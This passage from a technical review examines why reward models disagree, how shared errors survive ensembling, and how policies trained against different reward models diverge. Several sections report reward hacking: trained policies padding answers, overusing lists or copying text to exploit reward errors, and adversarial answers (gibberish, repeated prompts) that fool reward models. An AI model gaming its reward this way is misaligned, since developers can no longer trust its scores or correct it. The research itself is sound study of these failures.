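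The reversal happened in two steps. An answer's score depends on the angle between its internal representation and the output layer's weights. In the original model, this angle differed by about 15 degrees between typical sound and harmful answers. Both kinds of further training reduced the gap to little more than one degree, and the harmful data also reversed it, leaving harmful answers about one degree closer to the weights than sound ones. The average margin went from 37 points in favour of the sound answer to about three points in favour of the harmful one. The gap shrank early in training, before the preference flipped, but Puri and Prakash have not established whether the flip requires the gap to shrink first.

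Their result comes from deliberately corrupted data and two reward models by one developer. They did not train a policy on the altered reward models, so the danger to a policy is plausible but untested here.

### Annotators who disagree

Even careful developers can collect conflicting labels, because people disagree about what a good answer is. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators agree about 63% of the time on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and lists the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as one of the reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of annotator disagreement on general requests, cites earlier research in which judgements of morality and toxicity varied with people's backgrounds.

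The Bradley–Terry formula shows how a divided group of labellers can split reward models. If a share p of labellers prefers the first answer, the margin that best fits their labels is

margin = log( p / (1 − p) )

Suppose 60% of one team's labellers would refuse a request and 40% would answer it. A well-trained reward model then scores refusing 0.41 higher than answering. If another team's labellers split 40 to 60, its reward model scores refusing 0.41 lower. The two models rank the responses in opposite orders, even though each fits its labels perfectly. For a calculation that 95% of labellers mark correctly, the score difference is 2.94, and only a very different group of labellers would reverse it.

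People rarely disagree about whether an answer is a refusal, but it is harder to judge whether it should be one. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of how language models handle unsafe requests, six annotators labelled the same 100 answers as refusals or compliance. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 90.5%, where zero means no better than chance.

LLM judges can be unreliable even at the easier task of recognizing a refusal. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects cultural knowledge, three people reviewed 500 responses that a judge had labelled as refusals. By majority vote, they found that 27.2% contained a real answer. When reward models disagree because of such labels, the disagreement comes from a mistake about what the text says, and someone can settle it by rereading the response.

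Outside safety, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Scores from six leading reward models followed the average human rating less closely when annotators disagreed or when the answers were about equally good.

Part of that drop is expected on statistical grounds. Correlations fall when the items are nearly equal, because there is less real difference to detect. An average of 25 ratings is also less precise when the ratings are scattered. But a reward model still gives these answers different scores, and GRPO turns even small differences into a training signal. Two reward models may then push the policy in different directions on answers that people value equally.

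### Correctness and presentation in reasoning

Reward models sometimes disagree about reasoning because one of them misses a mistake. In many of RewardBench's code pairs, the correct and faulty programs differ by only one or two tokens. Lambert and colleagues found that accuracy on the reasoning section ranged from 35% to 97%, so the weakest and strongest models must have disagreed on more than 60% of the pairs. Running the code can show which model was right.

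Reward models can also disagree about two answers that are both correct. Zhou and Li (2026) built a test for this, *RMGAP*, with 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each task has four answers whose styles differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. For mathematics and code, they verified that the answers were correct. For each answer, they then had language models write a prompt that only that answer's style suited. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation to give at a safety workshop for teenagers.

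The best purpose-trained scalar model, a Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, scored the response in the requested style higher in 65.85% of reasoning pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It reached 73.24% on safety, but Zhou and Li used only harmless prompts and removed refusals, so that figure covers only the style of helpful answers.

The same reward model is much better at identifying correct answers than at matching a requested style. In Puri and Prakash's tests, it picked the correct answer out of four on 75.7% of RewardBench 2's maths tasks. In RMGAP, it picked the answer in the requested style out of four correct ones on 42% of reasoning tasks. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the large gap suggests that presentation causes many of the disagreements between good reward models when both answers are correct.

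Zhou and Li think reasoning is hard in their test because derivations and code leave little room for style, so the answers are hard to tell apart. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, so the differences in style may not match those in real use.

A single reward model can also rank the same answers differently when a request is reworded. Zhou and Li worded each request in three ways without changing its meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time, averaged over the four domains. The figure was below 2% for a small Qwen model prompted to act as an LLM judge and rank all four answers at once, and 16% for a much larger Qwen model. Some disagreement between two judges may therefore be no greater than the inconsistency of either judge alone.

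Every request in RMGAP specifies a style. When a request doesn't, reward models fall back on default preferences, which vary from model to model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length and a correct one padded to almost 480 words. An ideal reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often whether it was short or long.

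An older reward model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and did worse when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. When the older and newer models disagree about a long correct answer, the older one may be right only because it scores long answers higher.

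To remove the habit, Fein and colleagues averaged the internal representations of long answers and of short answers and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length one. They then subtracted that direction from each new representation h before the model calculated its score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The correction narrowed the gap between long and short correct answers and barely affected general performance, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 falling from 70.1% to 69.3%. The length preference can therefore be partly separated from the judgement of correctness. The results cover each reward model separately, so they don't show whether the corrected models agree with one another more often.

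Other biases were more consistent or harder to remove. All five models penalised hedging, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. All five also deferred to users who suggested a wrong answer, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly, at rates ranging from 24% for one Skywork model to 63% for the DeBERTa model. The same subtraction could not remove this deference without also weakening agreement with users who were right.

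### Which disputes can a check settle?

When two reward models prefer different answers to a calculation and only one answer is right, a verifier can usually show which model is correct, whatever the reason for their scores. With refusals, two developers may both have good reasons for different choices. A service for security professionals might answer a question about malware that a homework helper for children declines, and a reward model trained for either service could be scoring the response correctly for that service.

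The contrast is weaker in practice than in principle. A verifier can't choose between two answers that both reach the right result, and the model being trained often writes such pairs. Reward models then disagree about explanation, length or tone, and a developer has to decide which to prefer, as with refusals. A verifier may also accept a correct result that follows from faulty steps.

Many disagreements about safety have little to do with differences between defensible policies. UltraRM preferred compliance on 82% of the dangerous requests in RewardBench, a preference few developers would defend for a public product. In other cases the prompt was unclear, a judge mislabelled an answer, or the reward models had no information about why the user was asking. The experiments with added instructions and stated motives suggest a practical test, which is to supply the missing information and score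 the answers again. If the reward models then agree, their disagreement was not about values.

Questions about harm can also turn on facts rather than taste. In one of Puri and Prakash's financial examples, a user owes $11,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and has a new job whose employer will match pension contributions of up to 6% of salary. The harmful answer advises paying off the card first, on the grounds that the interest costs more each month than the match is worth in a year. The interest is about $200 a month and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year, so simple arithmetic refutes the argument. In a medical example, a two-year-old has had a first seizure with a fever, and the answers differ on whether a doctor needs to see her that day. No program can check that, but a paediatrician can.

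Some questions that seem to require reasoning have no correct answer to check against. Two summaries of the evidence on a new drug might both be accurate while one stresses the promising trials and the other their small size. Neither a program nor a single expert could determine with certainty which is better. The penalty for hedging is a particular problem here because a cautious answer is often the most accurate when the evidence is unsettled. Such requests are common. Explanations of concepts made up 23.6% of the open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues collected from real conversations.

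After these checks, the remaining choice is how much risk to accept in return for how much help. Some developers make this choice explicit by training one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, but someone must still decide how to weigh the two scores.

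## Does disagreement show that the reward is wrong?

If only one of two answers is right and two reward models disagree about which, one of the models is wrong. If they agree, they may still both be wrong. The same is true of refusals when the developer's policy determines whether the model should refuse. Disagreement can therefore reveal errors that only some of the models make, but adding more models doesn't reveal an error that they all make.

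### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise by splitting up each reward model's error. Once all the scores are on a common scale, the score that model j gives to an answer is

scoreⱼ = q + bⱼ + c + uⱼ

where q is the answer's true quality and bⱼ is the model's arbitrary zero point for the prompt. The shared error c is the same for every model. If all of them overrate confident answers by one point, that point is part of c. The individual error uⱼ belongs to model j alone. In the simplest version, both errors vary from answer to answer, average zero over the possible answers, and are independent of each other.

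Averaging the scores of J models leaves c as it was, because every score contains it. The individual errors partly cancel, so

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Subtracting the mean removes q and c, which all the scores have in common. If the developer has also removed the zero points, only the individual errors remain:

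expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

This formula does not include the shared error. Without the step that removes zero points, disagreement would also include differences in zero points, as most of the score variance among Banerjee and colleagues' ten models did.

Now suppose that every model has the same total error variance, σ² = Var(c) + Var(u). The correlation ρ between two models' errors is then the shared fraction, Var(c) / σ², and the formulas become

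variance of the average's error = σ² × [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The two quantities add up to σ². Among sets of models with the same individual accuracy, more disagreement therefore means a more accurate average. The first two rows of the table show this for four reward models with an error variance of 1.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Correlation | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
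|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

When the models' errors are independent, the models disagree a lot, and averaging their scores removes three-quarters of the error variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.65, there is about a third as much disagreement, but averaging removes only a quarter of the variance. A developer who took disagreement as a warning sign would therefore pick the correlated models, even though their average is less accurate.

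In the third row, the shared error stays at 0.65 while the individual errors grow. Disagreement returns to 0.75, but this time the average gets worse. The same disagreement can occur with an error variance of 0.25 or 0.90.

The figure of 0.65 has some basis in data. Afrin and Shihab got it by fitting their formulas to the scores that two reward models gave to answers from a small language model. The fit was rough, predicting a disagreement of 0.147 when the measured value was 0.176. It also treated a third reward model's scores as the answers' true quality.

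### What more reward models can add

Adding more models gradually averages out the errors specific to each one, but not the errors they share. If the correlation between the models' errors is 0.65, averaging four models reduces the error variance to 0.74 times that of a single model, and averaging a thousand would reduce it to 0.65 times.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding result for the policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from one training procedure, such as a run with a new random seed. As the number of reward models J grows, the policy trained on their average score approaches the policy that would result from training on the procedure's long-run average reward, and the gap in true reward between the two shrinks at a rate of 1/√J. The limit is the ideal policy if that long-run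 average equals the true reward. But if every run overrates the same kind of answer, the trained policy converges to one that has learned the mistake, which fits the shared errors that researchers have seen in trained policies.

An error that the reward models share has a larger effect when the KL penalty is weaker. Overrating an answer by two points multiplies its odds by about 7 when β is 1 and by about 55 when β is 0.5. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments on safety and summarisation, GRPO and DPO fell well short of that optimum. They did not test ensembles.

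A convenient way to express the loss is the effective number of votes, meaning the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate:

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four reward models with a correlation of ρ = 0.65 are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise this above 1/ρ, or about 1.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine LLM judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, while the expected number for independent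 judges was less than one.

Kohli tested nine judges on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench and found that together they were equivalent to 1.99 independent votes. Their majority vote chose the better answer 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Kohli did not report results for safety and reasoning pairs separately.

A panel can be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found only 2.6 effective votes among 21 judge configurations, yet the panel beat each of its members. A developer also needs correct labels to identify the best single judge.

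Combining models from different developers is a limited remedy for shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges all came from different families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open language models on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

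Correlation is only part of what determines how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, then

rate of both being wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors are wrong at the same time in 2.5% of cases. If the second model is replaced by one with a correlation of only 0.2 but an error rate of 8%, they are both wrong in 2.4% of cases. The lower correlation makes almost no difference because the new model is also less accurate.

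### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab's proof of this is short. Choose any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Now suppose that the true quality is really q + h and the shared error is really c − h. Each model's score is then

(q + h) + bⱼ + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + bⱼ + c + uⱼ

which is exactly what it was before. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly, so no calculation on the scores can choose between them, however elaborate it is.

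Suppose every reward model in a set scores confident answers one point above hedged ones. The scores would be the same whether confident answers are one point better or the two kinds are equally good and every model has the same bias. Fein and colleagues could tell that their five reward models penalised hedging unfairly only because they knew which answers were correct.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, reached the same conclusion for votes. They consider AI agents whose outputs depend on the truth only through a shared representation, which similar training might produce. If the combined verdict depends only on that representation, the same pattern of votes is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%, and adding agents does not narrow the range.

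Extra assumptions can get around this limit if they are true. The Dawid–Skene method, a standard way to estimate raters' accuracy without an answer key, assumes that raters' errors are independent once the correct label is fixed, but LLM judges' errors are not. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%).

Checking for contradictions can reveal some of the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues paired claims with their opposites, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and this is clear without knowing which claim is true. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their direct answers, depending on the dataset. It missed cases in which a model accepted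 the false claim and rejected the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. The check does not work on preferences from a scalar reward model. Swapping the two answers in a pair only changes the sign of the margin, so the model can never prefer each answer to the other.

### What can serve as an outside check?

In mathematics, a verifier can show whether a reward is wrong. Most safety questions have no verifier, so researchers often use a stronger reward model or an LLM judge instead. They estimate each reward model's error by subtracting the checking model's score from that model's score. Any noise in the checking model's score therefore enters every estimate and looks like an error the reward models share.

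Afrin and Shihab simulated this with an average whose error variance was 0.625. Measuring the errors against a checker with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimated error variance of 1.63. With two checkers, they calculated the errors against each and took the covariance between the two sets, which gave an estimate of 0.62. The correction works only if the two checkers' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors.

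Real checkers may fall far short of that. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models they had kept out of their ensembles, one based on Llama and one on Mistral. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts it was −0.21, so they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders. Both were fair guides to the mathematics, which could be checked against known solutions. Where at least one answer was correct, they ranked a correct one first on 73% and 66% of problems. The open-ended prompts had no such test of which checker was right, if either was. Afrin and Shihab did not report safety prompts separately, but a developer who uses one stronger reward model to check refusals has the same problem.

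Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, derived a way to estimate how far each checker shares a panel's errors, given at least two judges and two checkers. The method assumes that a single factor accounts for all the shared error. The data cannot confirm this assumption, but Sunkavalli's preliminary test can reject it in some cases. Both real panels, one of human raters and the other of LLM judges from six providers, failed the test.

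A simpler check is to ask people to judge a random sample. In Chang and Zhang's worked example, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 papers to human experts, who would normally never see the other 800. If the experts read a random 192 of those 800, they can estimate, to within 50 papers and with 95% confidence, how many acceptable papers the AI reviewers missed. Adding more AI reviewers does not increase the number of papers the experts must read.

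To estimate how often reward models share a mistake, people could label a random sample of the preference pairs on which all the models agree. About 400 labels would give the rate to within five percentage points. For safety, the labellers would need a written policy to apply, or their own differences about when to refuse would look like errors in the reward.

### Six ways to combine five reward models

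Errors in the average matter most when a developer searches for high scores. In best-of-n sampling, for instance, the models are more likely to have overrated the top-scoring answer than the others. Afrin and Shihab proved that the expected overstatement for the chosen answer, apart from the arbitrary zero point, is at most √(2v log n), where v is the variance of the average's error. The result assumes that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. With 32 answers, the limit is 1.3 points for the four independent models in the table above and 2.3 points for the four with a correlation of 0.65.

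They then tested how much the rule for combining scores matters. SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and five reward models scored them. Three of the five were versions of the same DeBERTa-based model, and the other two were based on Gemma and Mistral. They did any tuning on separate problems, then used each rule to choose one answer to each of 120 test problems.

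| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 | 7.5% | 3.3–12.5% |
| CARE, which tries to separate quality from shared bias | 11 | 9.2% | 4.2–14.2% |
| Plain mean | 12 | 10.0% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |
| Weights that minimise the estimated error variance | 13 | 10.8% | 5.8–16.7% |

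Only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer to find. The top three rules each got one more problem right than the plain mean, a difference well within chance. One of those three penalises disagreement, so the penalty brought no measurable benefit.

The rules differed more clearly in how much they overrated the answers they chose. The best single model overrated its choices by about 0.10 more than the mean did, and only the variance-minimising weights overrated theirs as little as the mean. Afrin and Shihab also compared ensembles of different sizes, averaging the results over every possible choice of members. Five models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one model alone (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and they overrated their choices less.

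This is weak evidence for ranking the rules. Only about 3% of the language model's answers were correct, so each comparison rests on a handful of problems from a single subject, and none concerned safety. Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error of the chosen answers, but with 80 pairs of answers to check against, the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a tight limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

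### When disagreement does find errors

Large disagreements are still worth investigating. If two models' scores for an answer differ by d points on a common scale, at least one model is wrong by d/2 points or more. A gap of six points therefore guarantees an error of at least three points, while the guaranteed minimum for a gap of 0.2 points is only 0.1.

Ordinary disagreement among reward models is only a weak sign that the reward is wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained sets of reward models to judge summaries. They took the labels from another reward model, so they could calculate the error in each prediction exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variance. In a separate test with human labels, they used disagreement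 to choose 4,096 comparisons for training, and the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

Gleave and Irving suspect that their reward models were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained language model. They did train the whole network for each model, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' ten heads share a frozen backbone and so can differ even less. The spread among those heads is therefore probably no better as a guide to error.

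Disagreement is a better sign of error when the judges are LLMs from different families. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the majority was right 90.9% of the time when all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the time when they did not. These figures imply that checking every disputed pair would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes, but the judges disputed 681 of the 1,000 pairs. Disagreement between only two models catches a smaller share of errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

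Disagreement was a much better sign of low quality in answers written to provoke it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above average and a second scored very low. The correlation between disagreement and quality, as scored by a larger gold reward model, was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the answers written to provoke disagreement.

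They also attacked three leading reward models in this way. Human annotators confirmed that the attacked model had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of the cases they checked. One model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

The correlation of −0.70 may overstate how well disagreement alone predicts quality. Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol for both the spread between two scores and the first score minus a multiple of the second, and they don't make clear which they compared with quality. In their attacks the multiple was between 8 and 12, so a high value of the weighted difference mostly means that the second model gave a very low score. If they used that measure, the correlation could largely reflect how well the second model recognises bad answers.

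The answers were useful in any case. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected examples and trained a new reward model, and after two rounds their attack stopped working. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, from 85.4% to 85.1% on safety and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed most of the improvement. They acknowledge that the search can miss bad answers that all the reward models score highly. To find those, a developer has to check cases where the models agree.

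## What changes in the trained model when its reward model is replaced?

Two reward models with the same accuracy on test data can produce quite different policies. Training moves the policy towards answers that are not in the test data, and reward models that agree on familiar answers often disagree on these. This happens even when the reward models differ only in their random seed.

### Reward models that differ only in a seed

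In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained Google's small language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of web text. They fine-tuned each copy into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. They did this at three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

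The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out test data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

The differences appeared in best-of-n sampling. To make scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues had added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero, which largely fixes the arbitrary zero point. Choosing the best of 64 Reddit summaries raised the average score by 2.21 points when measured with the reward model used to choose them. The gain was 1.96 points when measured with reward models that had the same pretraining seed, and 1.68 points with those that had a different one.

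About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when a reward model with a different pretraining seed did the scoring. The share was about a fifth at the smallest model size, so larger models did not reduce it.

Reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of two summaries was better 22% of the time, compared with 14% for models that shared a pretraining seed. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, they disagreed 74% of the time, compared with 57% for models that shared a seed. Some of these disagreements are harmless, because several of the 64 summaries may be about equally good. But changing the seed is a much smaller change than the switch from Llama to Gemma that Christian and colleagues studied, so reward models from different developers probably disagree more.

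### Why training widens the disagreement

Preference labels constrain a reward model only on the kinds of answers in the dataset. Many scoring rules fit those labels equally well but differ on other kinds of answers, and the random seed helps determine which rule a model learns. Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification.

Disagreement would grow in training even if no reward model became less reliable on unfamiliar answers. Because the best policy under a KL penalty weights answers by e^(r/β), it favours those that its own reward model happens to overrate. Suppose that this model's individual errors follow a bell curve with variance v and are unrelated to the rest of its score. On the trained policy's answers, they then average

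v / β

instead of zero. A second reward model with independent errors still has an average error of zero on the same answers. With v = 1 and β = 1, a gap of one point opens between the two models, and halving β doubles it. Errors that both models share also grow, but they open no gap.

The policy also shifts toward outputs on which the reward models make larger errors. To track this, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per Reddit post every 2,000 training steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, most of all when the KL penalty was weak, and it was lower for models with different pretraining seeds. Part of the fall may occur because a policy trained with a weak penalty tends to write five similar summaries, which are harder to rank consistently.

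### What five seeds can and cannot fix

Averaging the scores of reward models with different seeds should help if the models make different mistakes, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did. They compared single reward models with the mean score of five models that shared a pretraining seed and the mean score of five that did not, using a larger T5 reward model as the evaluator. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the original policy 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90.0% with five that had different ones.

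Reinforcement learning showed a bigger difference because it moves the policy further. The table gives the evaluator's average score for policies trained to be helpful with the smallest reward models. A lower β means a weaker KL penalty.

| Source of the reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, same pretraining seed | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
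| Mean of five, different pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The choice of reward makes little difference when the penalty (β) is strong. If the penalty is weak, the policy trained on a single reward model collapses, while the policy trained on five reward models with different pretraining seeds mostly avoids collapse, though it also does worse than at β = 0.05. With the largest reward models, none of the three policies collapsed at β = 0.025, and their scores ranged only from 2.32 to 2.55.

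These scores are probably too high, because the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the models it was checking. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a general language model, as the judge instead, they found more reward hacking.

Some hacks survived every ensemble because all five members made the same mistake. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training, about half of the model's answers were lists when the reward came from the ensemble or from any of three of the five single reward models. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and dropped numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. On that task, ensembles helped only slightly, and the type of seed made almost no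 difference.

None of the three tasks tests reasoning or safety. The models are also much smaller than today's, so the collapse at β = 0.025 is better evidence of how reward hacking happens than of how soon it would happen in today's models.

### Seventeen reward models and one policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its benchmark score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark and tested how well its scores predict results in use. Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, and 113 reward models chose among them. The benchmark scores predicted results very well in this best-of-n sampling, with a correlation of 0.87 between a reward model's score and the average test result of its chosen answers. The benchmark's maths section predicted results on maths and coding tests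 especially well.

They then trained the same policy against 17 of their own reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, uses the scores themselves. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests. An existing DPO-trained version of the model averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
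|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, with labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Benchmark scores distinguished the bad reward models from the good ones, but did not predict which good ones would produce better policies. The nine reward models in the first row have benchmark scores spanning 19 points, while the policies trained with them score within 1.2 points of one another. The correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published results, is −0.26, which with only nine models is no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

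The three reward models built on Llama have the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but training with them barely improved the policy. The top scorer, at 72.9, improved it by 0.4 points, while the reward model that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

They did not establish why. One possible reason is that reward models score text from their own base model's family somewhat higher than other reward models do, a finding they report in their appendix. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tülu policy towards a style that the policy imitates badly, but nobody has tested this.

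The result also covers a narrower range of models than "different base models" suggests. PPO is awkward to run when the reward model and the policy use different tokenisers, so Malik and colleagues used only reward models that share Tülu's tokeniser. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct even come from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy does not always ruin training. In Eisenstein and colleagues' helpfulness experiment, T5 reward models successfully trained a policy from the unrelated PaLM 2 family.

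### Why accuracy predicts so little

Malik and colleagues' result holds for more than one policy. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families against each of 13 reward models. They used general prompts and measured quality with a separate reward model. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

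Their explanation starts from how training changes an answer's probability. In a simplified model of the policy, each answer y has a raw score that determines its probability π(y), and that raw score changes at the rate

π(y) × (reward of y − average reward)

Reward model errors have little effect when they fall on answers that the policy almost never produces, because π(y) is close to zero. They have a large effect when they fall on common answers, though some of these errors improve the trained model.

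Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The excellent answer's raw score then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre one's at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. The policy therefore settles on mediocre answers, possibly for a long time. A less accurate reward model that gives the mediocre answer −1 avoids this and improves the policy faster, because only the excellent answer then scores above average.

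Whether an error does harm therefore depends on what the policy already tends to write, which a leaderboard can't measure. Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the reward model scores all the worse answers below the policy's current average. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement also stayed below 0.4.

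### Reasoning in the finished model

Malik and colleagues report their PPO results as a single average, so a policy that gained on mathematics and lost elsewhere would look unchanged. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) report reasoning separately in *R-Align*. They used two models that write out a verdict, Qwen3-14B (as an LLM judge) and RRM-32B (a generative reward model), whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score over general, science, coding and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

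RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each written justification with a reference one. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. In the paper's example, someone's presentation has gone badly, and a judge correctly prefers the comforting reply but does so because the reply has bullet points. This verdict doesn't lower the judge's accuracy, but a policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write bullet points instead of comforting replies.

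They also trained the policy with five other versions of the reward, including reward models trained to give the right reasons. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the policy's score fell from 67.6% to between 58.3% and 67.2%. On a coding test it went from 50.8% to between 47.4% and 51.5%, and on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat quality, it rose from 26.5% to between 46.6% and 60.2%. The training prompts came from ordinary conversations, and for reasoning the choice of reward model mostly determined how much the policy lost. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the nine-point range amounts to fewer than three of them.

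*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar pattern with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model produced about 3% higher accuracy on the 2025 AIME than the smallest, while results on code differed by less than 1%. With the smallest, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers.

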